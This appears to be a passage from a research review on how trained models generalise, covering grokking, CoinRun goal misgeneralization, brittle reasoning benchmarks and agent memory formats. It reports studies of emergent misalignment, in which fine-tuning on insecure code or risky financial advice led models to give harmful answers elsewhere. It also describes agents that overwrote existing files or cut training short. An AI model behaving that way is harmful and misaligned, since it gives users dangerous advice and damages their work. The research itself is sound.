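A similar limit applies to a system that must hold several objects in memory at once. In *Bound by semanticity*, Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025) analyse a model that receives two items and then a third, called the probe. In one task, the model must identify which item is more similar to the probe. In the other, the probe is identical to one of the items, and the model must identify which one. The model treats everything within a certain distance of an item as equally similar to it, and everything farther away as not similar at all.

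Let b be the average share of all possible items that fall within this distance. In the similarity task, the model answers correctly when exactly one item is close enough to the probe, and otherwise picks at random. If this share is the same everywhere, its accuracy is 1/2 + b − b². In the identity task, the model picks at random only when the wrong item is also within the distance, so its accuracy is 1 − b/2.

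| Share of items treated as similar (b) | Correct on similarity | Correct on identity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 25% | 69% | 88% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 75% | 69% | 63% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

Until b reaches 50 percent, making a representation coarser improves accuracy on similarity but reduces it on identity. Beyond that, accuracy falls on both, so merging more items doesn't always help a system generalise. The limit becomes stricter with more items. When b is 50 percent, accuracy on identity falls from 75 percent with two items to 47 percent with four and 25 percent with eight.

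These limits depend on the model being unable to compare distant items. If it could measure every similarity exactly, it could do both tasks almost perfectly. Nurisso and colleagues report that the limits also appear in an image-recognition network and in vision-language models, which suggests that they do not come only from the simplified mathematics.

### Human categories in language models

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared how language models and people group words. It used 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s, several of them by Rosch. The data include ratings of how typical each item is of its category. For example, a robin was rated a more typical bird than a bat, which the original researchers had included as a poor example.

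Shani and colleagues took embeddings of these items from more than 40 models. An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a word, and can be treated as a point in space. They then sorted the embeddings with k-means, a method that divides points into a chosen number of groups so that each point is as close as possible to the average of its group.

Agreement between these groups and the human categories is scored so that 0 is chance and 1 is identical groupings. At each model's best layer, the average score was about 0.55. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models 100 times larger. For embeddings at the input layer, the reported average is about 0.45, but the scores for individual models and datasets are all below 0.3. The best-layer result is therefore clearer evidence that the models' embeddings reflect human categories.

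The embeddings matched human ratings of typicality less well. Shani and colleagues ranked items by how close they were to the name of their category, for example "robin" to "bird", and compared this ranking with the human one. Most correlations were below 0.2, where 1 means identical rankings. At the input layer, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored about 0.15 on all three datasets, while Word2Vec, a much simpler method from 2013, scored between 0.35 and 0.44.

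A model could have information about typicality even if the correlation is weak. In the square example, height gives the exclusive-or but no information about colour, which a readout can find in another direction. Similarly, a model could represent typicality in a direction that has little effect on the distance between "robin" and "bird". The test compares embeddings and doesn't involve prompting the models to judge which birds are typical.

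### Do language models compress more than people?

Shani and colleagues also claim that language models compress concepts more efficiently than people do, but lose some of their meaning. To test this, they give each grouping the score

L = I(X; C) + β × D

where I(X; C) is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is. D is the distortion, measured here as the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its group, and β sets how much distortion counts. A lower score is better. The formula resembles the one that puts a price on each bit, but it measures loss by the distance between embeddings instead of by the effect on decisions.

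With β set to 1, the models' groups scored better than the human categories for every number of groups tested. But the comparison favours the models, because k-means chooses groups to minimise distortion. The human data contain categories and ratings, not positions in space, so calculating the distortion of human categories also requires embeddings from a model.

Suppose six words have embeddings at 0, 1, 4, 5, 8 and 9 on a line. With two groups, k-means puts the first three words together and the last three together. The score is 1 bit plus a distortion of 2.9, or 3.9. If people group the words the same way but swap the words at 4 and 5, their grouping scores 1 + 4.7 = 5.7. It scores worse only because people's judgments of which words are similar differ from the distances between the embeddings. With the same number of groups, a human grouping could beat the best one k-means can find only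 if its groups were less equal in size, which lowers the number of bits.

The choice of items may also put the human categories at a disadvantage. Psychologists deliberately included poor examples, such as the bat, which can increase the distance between members of a category. Distortion also depends on the scale of the embeddings. Doubling every coordinate quadruples it without changing any of the groups, so a β of 1 gives distortion the same weight in every model only if the embeddings share a common scale.

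Shani and colleagues suggest that human categories look inefficient because they support flexible reasoning. As evidence that compression and ability differ, they found no significant correlation between L and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects (−0.20 across 13 models). With so few models, only a correlation stronger than about 0.55 in either direction would have been statistically significant, so the result doesn't rule out a moderate relationship.

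Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, found a correlation of 0.69 between compression and performance at sorting news articles by topic across 15 language models. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Yadav measured compression differently, so the finding doesn't directly contradict the other result. Representing broad classes may also help more with sorting news than with answering exam questions.

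Shani and colleagues could not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because they needed access to the models' embeddings. They also did not measure reasoning, and they describe their scores as a proxy that leaves out some aspects of human abstraction. To test the explanation, researchers would need to give people and models the same inferences to make, such as whether a fact about robins is also true of penguins, and compare their mistakes.

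## Why trained models extend a rule beyond its range

Several rules can fit the same examples but give different answers for new cases. A neural network trained on examples learns one of these rules, then applies it to cases that nobody has checked. Even when training favours a general solution over a memorised one, the general solution can be wrong. Ilievski and colleagues point out that the main mathematical theories of generalisation assume that new cases come from the same source as the training data. When they don't, there is no general guarantee that the learned rule will hold.

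### How a general solution replaces a memorised one

Researchers often study this choice with modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, 100 + 20 gives 7. Researchers train a small network on some of the 113² = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and test it on the rest. The network often learns the training pairs perfectly but fails on the others, then gets those right too after much more training. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

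In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) describe a competition between two circuits, or mechanisms inside the network that produce its answers. One circuit memorises the training pairs, and the other uses a method that works for every pair. Training rewards the network for scoring the right answer much higher than the wrong ones, which takes large parameters, while weight decay, a penalty on the parameters' combined size (the parameter norm), favours smaller ones. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same scores with a smaller norm, and the more efficient circuit ends up stronger.

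Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. The general circuit already handles any new training pair, so it doesn't have to change when the training set grows, but the memorising circuit has to store each new pair. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the general circuit has a fixed penalty of 200 and the memorising circuit has a penalty of 0.1 per pair. The memorising circuit is more efficient at 1,000 pairs, where its penalty is 100, but less efficient at 5,000, where its penalty is 500. The two penalties are equal at 2,000 pairs, which is the critical size in this example.

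The delay arises because the network learns to memorise faster than it learns the general method. By the time the general circuit forms, the network already answers every training pair correctly, but it can still reduce the penalty by strengthening that circuit and weakening the memorising one. Varma and colleagues tested this explanation in a simulation that replaced the learned circuits with two ready-made lookup tables. When they made the general table less efficient, it never took over. When the simulation learned both tables at the same speed, there was no delay.

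They then measured efficiency in real networks. To isolate memorisation, they trained networks on random answers, which follow no rule. For the general method, they used networks trained on large datasets and checked that this method produced more than 95 percent of the output. As the training set grew, the memorising networks needed a larger norm to produce the same scores, while the general ones did not. The results varied a lot with the networks' random starting values, and in extreme cases memorisation could be more efficient than the general method.

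The theory also made a more surprising prediction, that a network could lose a general solution it had already learned. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the pairs, then continued training on only a small subset. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell from perfect to almost zero, although the network had seen no new or conflicting examples. This threshold was the same for every strength of weight decay. The theory predicts this because it holds that only the ratio between the two circuits' penalties matters, and changing the weight decay multiplies both penalties by the same number.

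The two circuits might also coexist near the critical size, and the theory allows for partial accuracy there without requiring it. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks, each on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs (12 to 16 percent of the total). At least six ended with partial accuracy on the pairs left out of training, including one that reached 83 percent. Many others stayed at partial accuracy for millions of passes through the data before they generalised fully.

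A general solution needs fewer resources than a memorised one only when it replaces enough memorised cases. Here, the general solution has smaller parameters, and the model reaches it after longer training.

### Challenges to the efficiency explanation

Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their explanation is that it relies on weight decay, because networks sometimes generalise late without it. They suggest that another feature of training may favour the general circuit in those cases.

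Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) suggest instead, in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, that a network may first fit the data with its initial features and learn more suitable ones only later. According to *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), Kumar and colleagues observed late generalisation on modular addition without weight decay, while the weight norm was rising.

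Rounding errors can explain why this is hard to reproduce. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that after a network fits its training data, it keeps scaling up all its scores, which makes it more confident without changing its answers. To turn scores into probabilities, the computer adds up their exponentials. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding less than about one eight-millionth to 1 gives exactly 1, so an answer that scores 16 points below the right one adds nothing to the sum. The computed error then becomes zero, and the network can no longer learn from the right answer.

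Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential with a function that grows more slowly. Networks trained on 40 percent of the pairs then generalised without weight decay, even as their norm increased substantially. Removing the part of each update that only raises the scores eliminated the delay before the networks generalised. The delay also disappeared when the researchers encoded each number as a short string of random binary digits, which makes the pairs harder to memorise.

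Penalties on other properties of the parameters can have the same effect as weight decay. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, used penalties that favour parameters with many zeros or with a simpler matrix structure. Networks again memorised first and generalised later, in some cases while the Euclidean norm, which weight decay penalises, grew. The delay was inversely proportional to the product of the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the strength of the penalty, so halving the penalty's strength doubles the delay.

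A network can also learn the general solution from another network. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) trained a teacher on a 113-hour clock, then a student on 20 percent of the pairs for a 107-hour clock. The student failed to generalise from the correct answers alone, even after 30,000 rounds of training. When it was also trained to match the teacher's probabilities, it generalised quickly, without weight decay and with a rising norm. Singh and colleagues conclude that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is essential. But the teacher had already found the general method, so the experiment doesn't show which method the student would tend to learn on its own.

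Their critical size of about 25 percent may also depend on how long they trained their networks. Some networks that Varma and colleagues trained for much longer generalised from less than 17 percent of the pairs.

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tried to reconcile the two sides by holding the norm fixed throughout training. Without this constraint, networks generalised when their norm reached a particular value, which varied by only 1 to 2 percent across training sets of different sizes. Networks held above or below that value also generalised, but at different times. The time to generalise grew in proportion to e^(7.5ρ), where ρ is the norm divided by its usual value, so holding the norm 10 percent higher roughly doubles it. An experimenter who stopped too early would wrongly conclude that the higher norm had prevented generalisation.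 The formula fits a narrow range of norms in one type of network, and normalisation layers, which many modern networks contain, change the effect.

The general solution does not always have the smaller norm. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports on a task called sparse parity, in which the network must find the few digits in a string that determine the answer. The network generalised without delay, yet by the end of training the paper's measure of the norm was 1.6 to 2 times as large as when the network first fitted the data.

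The explanation is better supported when training includes weight decay. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares update rules for networks trained on modular addition. Some rules led to late generalisation, while others fitted the training set but left accuracy on the test pairs near zero for 15,000 passes. At the end of training, the networks that failed differed clearly from the others in how much weight remained in directions that don't affect the training answers. Weight decay normally removes this weight, but some update rules can preserve it.

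Together, the experiments support the weaker claim that training finds the general solution when something in the procedure favours it, as a penalty on the norm can. In modular addition, that solution is correct for every pair. In other tasks, a solution can be easy to learn and fit every training example but give wrong answers on other inputs.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only when it touches a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still ran to the end of the level and usually ignored it. The agents dodged enemies as well as before, so they had kept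 their skills but pursued the wrong goal.

The reward was correct, since agents earned it only by reaching the coin. But on the training levels, "run to the right" and "go to the coin" produced the same behaviour, so the reward could not favour either rule. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn whichever rule is simpler or brings more frequent feedback, which in this case was running to the right.

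The number of coins an agent collects is weak evidence of which rule it follows, because it often runs into the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained the same way got the moved coin in 59 percent of levels, compared with 55.5 percent for a baseline agent. The trained agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava better. It ran past the coin when the coin was not in its way.

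A few informative examples can make a large difference. Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin much more reliably when just 2 percent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. If an agent that ignores coins still collects 55 percent of the randomly placed ones by accident, it loses 0.02 × 0.45, or about 0.9 percent, of the possible reward. Without those levels, it would lose no reward by ignoring coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which coins appeared anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training, and the agent learned to find them anywhere.

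In another game, where a mouse had to find cheese in a maze, agents needed more variation in training to stop relying on location. Agents trained with the cheese in the top right corner still went there after Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese. When the cheese appeared at different spots in a small region around the corner during training, agents still relied on location, until the region was quite large. An agent can therefore keep a rule that sometimes failed in training, if the rule worked often enough.

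### Too broad, or about the wrong feature

The rule "birds fly" is too broad, but a reasoner can repair it by adding exceptions such as penguins. "Run to the right" depends on a different feature from "go to the coin", so it is neither broader nor narrower.

Both rules treat situations that call for different actions as if they were the same. But the CoinRun agent also tracks its distance from the right-hand end, which doesn't matter. Measuring that distance more precisely would not help it find the coin. It needs a description that includes the coin's position, and a reason to use it.

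Another of Langosco and colleagues' games is closer to the case of the birds. An agent earned a reward for every chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test, there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It had learned to collect keys without learning that they are useful only as long as there are more chests to open.

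Sometimes the training data don't determine whether a rule is wrong. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time. That choice is a mistake if the designer cared about shape, as children do when they learn the names of objects, but a success if the designer wanted yellow things.

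Different parts of the same agent can learn different rules. The CoinRun agent has an actor, which chooses its moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow and helps to train the actor. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. The actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimates fell on the other side. An actor that had learned to reach the wall should have stopped there.

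The permeable wall distinguishes two rules that produce the same behavior whenever the wall is solid. Langosco and colleagues also proposed a more general test, which compares how probable a path is for an agent pursuing some goal and for a mechanical policy with no goal. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of more than 99.9 percent that a path to the wrong place came from a goal-directed agent, compared with 7 percent for a policy that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, and it requires a list of the goals an agent might have.

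### Narrow training that spreads

Language models can also extend a narrow lesson too far after fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific set of examples. Betley and colleagues showed that models fine-tuned on insecure computer code may give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) later studied this effect in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, using several datasets, including risky financial advice, bad medical advice and answers about chemistry from a public website.

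Risky financial advice fits at least two rules: "give harmful advice about money" and "give harmful advice". Every training example is about money, so the examples don't show whether advice on other subjects should also be harmful. The models tended towards the broader rule, whereas a learner that followed the size principle would increasingly prefer the narrower one as the financial examples accumulated.

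Zhang and colleagues looked for ways to train a model that fit the financial data equally well but led to less misbehavior on other subjects. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct many times, varying the learning schedule, which sets the size of the training steps at each stage. Some schedules reduced the steps smoothly, some restarted them, and others raised and lowered them in cycles. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss, meaning a closer fit to the financial data, and a better harmlessness score than the other.

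Another language model scored harmlessness from 0 to 100. The table shows the largest advantage Zhang and colleagues found in any such pair.

| Number of test questions | Advantage on general questions | Advantage on questions about harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 18.8 | 15.7 |
| 50 | 10.2 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 4.1 | not tested |
| 320 | not tested | 2.1 |

When tested on only 24 questions, some runs seemed to avoid much of the harm, but choosing the largest difference among many pairs tends to select lucky results. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so going from 24 to 320 would reduce a chance difference of 15.7 points to about 4.3. The actual difference fell to 2.1, leaving little sign that a run had learned the narrower rule. In general, the better a run fitted the financial data, the more harmful its answers were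 elsewhere.

A narrow solution may still exist, because the search covered only one model and one dataset, and varied only the schedule. The training curves were also very similar, so all the runs may have reached similar solutions. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 paper, *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, in which Soligo and others found the general solution to be more efficient and more stable than the narrow one. This resembles the argument about modular addition, except that here the more efficient solution is unwanted.

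Fine-tuned models may misbehave broadly partly because they forget earlier training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on the most upvoted chemistry answers and on the most downvoted ones. Both sets made the models misbehave more broadly, though the downvoted answers had a larger effect. Since good chemistry answers don't teach a model to be harmful, they may instead weaken what it learned in safety training. In that case, the misbehavior comes from lost knowledge rather than an overextended rule.

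The spread is also uneven, with average harmlessness ranging from 73 to 99 across questions in one set of results. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues compared the models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They used 128 main directions to describe the changes for the training prompts, and found that the same directions captured most of the change for unrelated test prompts (the cosine between the actual and reconstructed changes was about 0.7 to 0.9).

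The more a test prompt's activity resembled that of the training prompts before training, the more similarly the two changed. At layer 32, this similarity explained about 84 percent of the variation between prompts, compared with 3 percent for random directions, but at the last layer it explained only 26 percent. The models may therefore extend a lesson furthest to prompts they already represent much like the training prompts, just as a readout trained on red shapes transfers to blue ones when the activity patterns line up. But these results are correlations from three combinations of models and data, and they depend heavily on which layer the researchers measured.

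### When a familiar method no longer works

A model that has learned a correct method can also apply it where the method's assumptions fail, like the people who kept using the water jar formula. Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MATH-Perturb* by taking 279 of the hardest problems from a widely used collection of competition mathematics and writing two new versions of each. The original method still worked on the simple version but not on the hard one, which looked similar to the original problem.

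For example, a problem might ask for the smallest value of x² − 6x + 13. Rewriting it as (x − 3)² + 4 shows that the answer is 4. A simple change would be to ask about x² − 8x + 21, where the same method gives 5. A hard change would be to keep the original expression but require x to be at least 5. The practised method still gives 4, but x can no longer be 3, and the correct answer is 8, at x = 5.

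Accuracy fell on the hard versions for all kinds of models, by about 16 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-mini and 13 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Huang and colleagues found cases where models applied a method they had learned without checking whether it still fitted. The wrong answers are better evidence of how often this happened than the fall in accuracy, because some of the altered problems are simply harder. In the example, a model that answers 4 has probably used the old method, but an answer of 11 comes from some other mistake.

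Kim and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to medicine in *Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning*. They wrote 100 questions in which a familiar clinical pattern suggests the wrong answer. A question in this style might describe a man on blood thinners who hit his leg hard on a table, and mention in passing that the leg is a prosthesis. A heavy blow to someone on blood thinners normally calls for a check for internal bleeding, but an artificial leg can't bleed.

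Physicians did better on the questions than the language models, including OpenAI's o1 and models from Google's Gemini series. The models were also overconfident. Because Kim and colleagues wrote the questions to provoke this error, the results don't show how often it would occur with ordinary patients. A model could also fail a question because it lacks a medical fact, rather than because it relies on a habit.

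Both studies cover models from 2024 and early 2025. Developers have replaced those models several times since, so the scores don't show how often a model from late 2026 makes such mistakes. The testing method is still useful because it compares a case where the familiar rule holds with a similar-looking case where it fails. Such a test needs new problems to remain informative, since a model trained on the altered versions could memorise their answers too.

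### The right answer from the wrong rule

A correct answer can come from a rule that would fail elsewhere. Beger and colleagues (October 2025) examined this in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* using ConceptARC, a set of puzzles about simple concepts such as "inside" and "above". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids with their transformed versions, and the solver must transform a new grid the same way. Beger and colleagues asked models for the rule as well as the finished grid, and judged whether the rule expressed the intended concept.

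Suppose the intended rule is to remove the tallest shape, and the model receives the grids as text, with each colour written as a number. If the tallest shape in every example also has the highest-numbered colour, "remove the shape with the highest number" fits the examples just as well. This shortcut gives the right grid only when the tallest shape has the highest-numbered colour. If that is true of nine test grids out of ten, the shortcut scores 90 percent.

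When the puzzles came as text, some models matched people's accuracy, but their rules expressed the intended concept much less often than people's did. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' ability to abstract. With images, accuracy understated that ability, because the models produced far fewer correct grids even though many of their rules still captured the right concept. They often failed only in carrying out the rule, so in Shanahan and Mitchell's terms, these models had formed the concept but could not apply it.

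A model or a person may produce an answer in one way and then describe another, so a stated rule is not conclusive evidence of the rule used. To confirm which rule a solver uses, an experimenter can change the puzzle so that the candidate rules give different answers, as the permeable wall did in CoinRun.

The models have also improved a great deal since then. ARC-AGI-3 is a newer benchmark of small interactive games with no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5 percent. In September 2026, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent on its Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

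A score of 62.7 percent on games of this kind is strong evidence that a model can work out how to act in unfamiliar situations, and it would be wrong to cite the 2025 ConceptARC results as evidence that GPT-6 Astra can't. But the ARC-AGI-3 score measures only how well the model plays, whereas Beger and colleagues also examined the rules behind the ConceptARC answers. A player could complete a game with the rule its designer intended or with a narrower one that happens to work on those levels, just as the CoinRun agent completed its training levels by running to the right.

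The score also depends on the harness, the software around the model. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with the foundation's Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's features to manage the model's context, the record of earlier steps that it can still consult. The model's training was the same in both cases, so the 37-point difference comes from how the harness handles information during the games. A failure on the Standard harness therefore need not mean that the model couldn't find the right rule.

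## How abstract an AI agent's stored experience should be

The software around a model can also carry information from one task to the next. A language-model agent works in a loop in which the model writes a command, a program runs it, and the model writes the next command based on the result. The model's parameters don't change during this loop, so unless the software saves something, the agent starts each task with no memory of earlier ones.

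Many agents therefore keep notes. After a task, the software prompts the model to turn the record of commands and results into a note or a reusable procedure, often called a skill. Before a new task, the software compares the task's embedding with those of the stored notes and adds the closest few to the prompt.

An AI agent's designer decides how much detail to keep in its notes. An agent that has ordered weightlifting benches from an online shopping cart could save every command it ran, a list of steps for ordering selected items, or the advice to check a cart before paying. Because the same experience can produce all three, researchers can vary the level of abstraction while keeping the model and tasks the same, and see which notes help most.

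### Four formats for the same experience

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, ran this comparison with coding agents, using four formats:

- A trace contains every command and its output, without the model's reasoning.
- A workflow contains a goal and the main commands for reaching it.
- A summary describes the task, what the agent did, and why it succeeded or failed.
- An insight gives general advice and leaves out specific files and other details.

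They tested the agents on six benchmarks, ranging from short programming problems to machine-learning research. For each task, the agent received three memories, all from other benchmarks. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. The table shows the results for GPT-5-mini, with scores converted to numbers of solved tasks.

| Benchmark (number of tasks) | No memory | Traces | Workflows | Summaries | Insights |
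|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 (100) | 91 | 94 | 92 | 93 | 93 |
| Aider Polyglot (100) | 47 | 49 | 47 | 46 | 47 |
| SWE-bench Verified (100) | 73 | 77 | 77 | 76 | 77 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (89) | 28 | 24 | 31 | 33 | 32 |
| ReplicationBench (90) | 10 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 17 |
| MLGym-Bench (12) | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Average score | 0.523 | 0.534 | 0.538 | 0.546 | 0.560 |

The average rises with each step towards more general notes, but the differences are small. With insights, the agent solved 18 more of the 491 tasks than it did without memory, and seven of those came from ReplicationBench. A net gain of 18 would be hard to explain by chance if fewer than about 75 tasks switched between solved and unsolved, but the scores don't show how many did.

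Traces made the agent worse on Terminal-Bench 2 and MLGym-Bench. Their overall gain of five tasks is too small to be statistically significant, even if no task went from solved to failed. The gain also depends on giving larger benchmarks more weight in the average. If all six benchmarks counted equally, traces would score 0.529, slightly below the 0.534 without memory.

The advantage of insights is smaller when every attempt is counted separately. Measured this way, the agent succeeded in 43.5 percent of attempts without memory, 43.8 percent with traces and 45.4 percent with insights. Insights also raised the best-of-three averages of two other models, by 2.6 points for DeepSeek V3.2 and 1.8 points for Qwen3-Coder.

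The four formats differ in length and style as well as abstraction, so Kim and colleagues compared insights with one another to separate these effects. They asked a model to guess which task each insight came from. They labeled the 30 percent of insights with the most accurate guesses task-specific and the 30 percent with the least accurate guesses task-agnostic.

On three benchmarks, the agent scored 0.523 with task-specific insights and 0.534 with task-agnostic ones. (Two averages in the table have the same values but come from a different set of benchmarks.) The difference is about one percentage point, or nine more successes in 870 attempts. The result is in the expected direction, but it is weak evidence that abstraction itself caused the larger difference between formats.

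### What the agents reused

Most of the useful knowledge was about how to approach a task. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the cases where an agent failed without memory but succeeded with an insight. Reusing an algorithm accounted for only 5.5 percent of the benefit. More often, the insights helped agents inspect files before editing them, test their changes or follow the rules for submitting an answer. In one case, advice about writing quick tests, learned from short programming problems, helped an agent repair a large web framework.

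A trace can fail because it contains details that don't suit the new task. One agent closely followed a stored trace that included an outdated option for a software library, and ran into an error. The trace also recorded the error message that the option had produced, but a record of what happened doesn't indicate which parts to copy.

General advice can also go wrong. One insight was to check that all necessary files were present before starting a resource-intensive experiment. An agent that had to train a program to navigate mazes used this advice to justify a short trial run instead of the full training, and failed. In Shanahan and Mitchell's terms, this is an error of application, because the advice was relevant but the agent drew the wrong conclusion from it.

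Other errors began when an agent mistook one kind of task for another. An agent working on a C++ program retrieved a workflow for creating files in R, another programming language, and overwrote the existing C++ files without checking their structure. Both tasks involved writing source files, but the R task didn't require the agent to preserve anything.

### A proof that treats detail as noise

Kim and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that transfer improves with abstraction. They divide a memory's embedding into a general part, g, which is useful in every domain, and a specific part, s, which belongs to the original domain. The memory's level of abstraction is the general part's share of the total squared length:

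A = |g|² / (|g|² + |s|²)

If t is the embedding of the new task, the memory's usefulness is proportional to

t · g − t · s

where the dot product measures how well two embeddings align. The total length is fixed, so adding general content means removing specific content. Kim and colleagues assume that specific detail acts as misaligned noise on a new task, and conclude that the expected benefit always increases with A.

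The conclusion depends heavily on the minus sign, which makes a memory less useful the more closely its details match the new task. But if both tasks use the same software library, for example, the exact name of a function helps. If details were random noise, they would match the new task no better than chance, and the second term would average zero. Details would then do harm only by taking up space that general content could have used.

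Suppose instead that matching details help, so the formula adds the second term. If the new task has a similarity of 0.4 to the direction of the general part and 0.3 to the direction of the specific part, the usefulness of a memory of length 1 is 0.4√A + 0.3√(1 − A). This reaches its maximum of 0.5 at A = 0.64, compared with 0.4 for a memory with no specific content (A = 1). If the similarity to the specific part is zero, the best memory is entirely general, as Kim and colleagues conclude.

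Their assumption is more reasonable for their experiment than for agents in general, because their agents received memories only from other benchmarks, and many details in those memories would not apply to the new tasks. An agent that works in the same office every day has more use for details such as file names and the quirks of its software.

### Skills from whole tasks and from subtasks

In *Break It Down, Pass It On*, Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026) varied how much of a task each skill covers. One type of agent worked through a whole task and then saved a single skill. Another divided the task into subtasks, such as logging in or filtering a cart, and saved one skill for each. Both used the same instructions for writing skills, either as text or as runnable code.

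Feng and colleagues tested 11 models on 417 tasks involving everyday apps (AppWorld), 300 office tasks (OfficeBench) and 92 data-analysis tasks (KramaBench). The agents started with no skills and built up a store as they worked through each benchmark. The table shows average success and, in brackets, the change from the same type of agent without skills.

| Each skill covers | No skills | Text skills | Code skills |
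|---|---|---|---|
| A whole task | 22.1% | 20.9% (−1.2) | 18.0% (−4.1) |
| A subtask | 24.8% | 26.7% (+1.9) | 25.3% (+0.5) |

These differences are in percentage points and are small, but when Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment on four of the models with the tasks in a different order, all four effects kept their direction and approximate size.

Individual models varied much more. GPT-OSS-120B's success rate on AppWorld fell from 27.3 to 1.0 percent when it used code skills from whole tasks. In 69 percent of those tasks, the agent stopped within two steps because it called a stored function once and treated the task as finished. Qwen3-235B solved 7.4 percent of the AppWorld tasks without skills and 18.0 percent with text skills from whole tasks. In general, skills from whole tasks were more likely to help when the agent did poorly without them.

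The agents that use subtasks also have a planner and retrieve skills more often, which might explain why their skills seemed more useful. To test this, Feng and colleagues gave subtask skills to agents that worked on whole tasks. These agents retrieved about as many skills as before, but their success rate was 9.9 points higher on average than with their own skills. On AppWorld, it was 12.4 points higher than with no skills. The test covered only two models, one of them GPT-OSS-120B, whose collapse with whole-task code accounts for part of the gap.

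Most of the skills came from tasks the agents had failed, about 75 percent for text and 77 to 83 percent for code. The share was similar for whole tasks and subtasks, though somewhat higher for code from whole tasks. Learning from failed tasks therefore doesn't explain the overall contrast, but it may have made every kind of skill less useful. An agent that saved skills only after confirmed successes might get different results.

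### A score that rewards both matching and breadth

Feng and colleagues looked for a way to predict which skills would help. They measured two properties by comparing each skill's embedding with those of all the tasks in a benchmark:

- Specificity is the probability that the skill is at least as similar to its closest task as two randomly chosen tasks are to each other.
- Abstractness measures how evenly the skill's similarity is spread across tasks. To calculate it, they divide each similarity by 0.1, take exponentials and rescale them to add up to 1. The exponential of the entropy of these shares gives an effective number of similar tasks, which they divide by the total number of tasks.

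The utility score is the product of the two. Suppose a benchmark has four tasks, whose six pairwise similarities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. With invented similarities, three skills would score as follows.

| Skill | Similarity to each task | Specificity | Abstractness | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order weightlifting benches | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Order selected items from a cart | 0.5, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
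| Check your work | 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

The advice "check your work" gets the highest possible abstractness score because it is equally dissimilar to every task. The abstractness score alone can't distinguish a useful general skill from an empty one, so the specificity score penalises skills that match no task.

In the experiments, agents succeeded more often on tasks where they had retrieved higher-utility skills. From the group of tasks with the lowest skill utility to the group with the highest, success rose from 14.0 to 24.5 percent for agents with whole-task skills, and from 22.8 to 31.0 percent for agents with subtask skills. When Feng and colleagues sorted the subtask results by specificity or abstractness alone, success first rose and then fell. Skills that scored very high on one of these properties tended to score low on the other.

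Both properties therefore seem to matter, but their sum and harmonic mean predicted success as well as their product did. With all three formulas, ranking five groups by utility gave exactly the same order as ranking them by success, and the success rates differed by at most 0.7 points.

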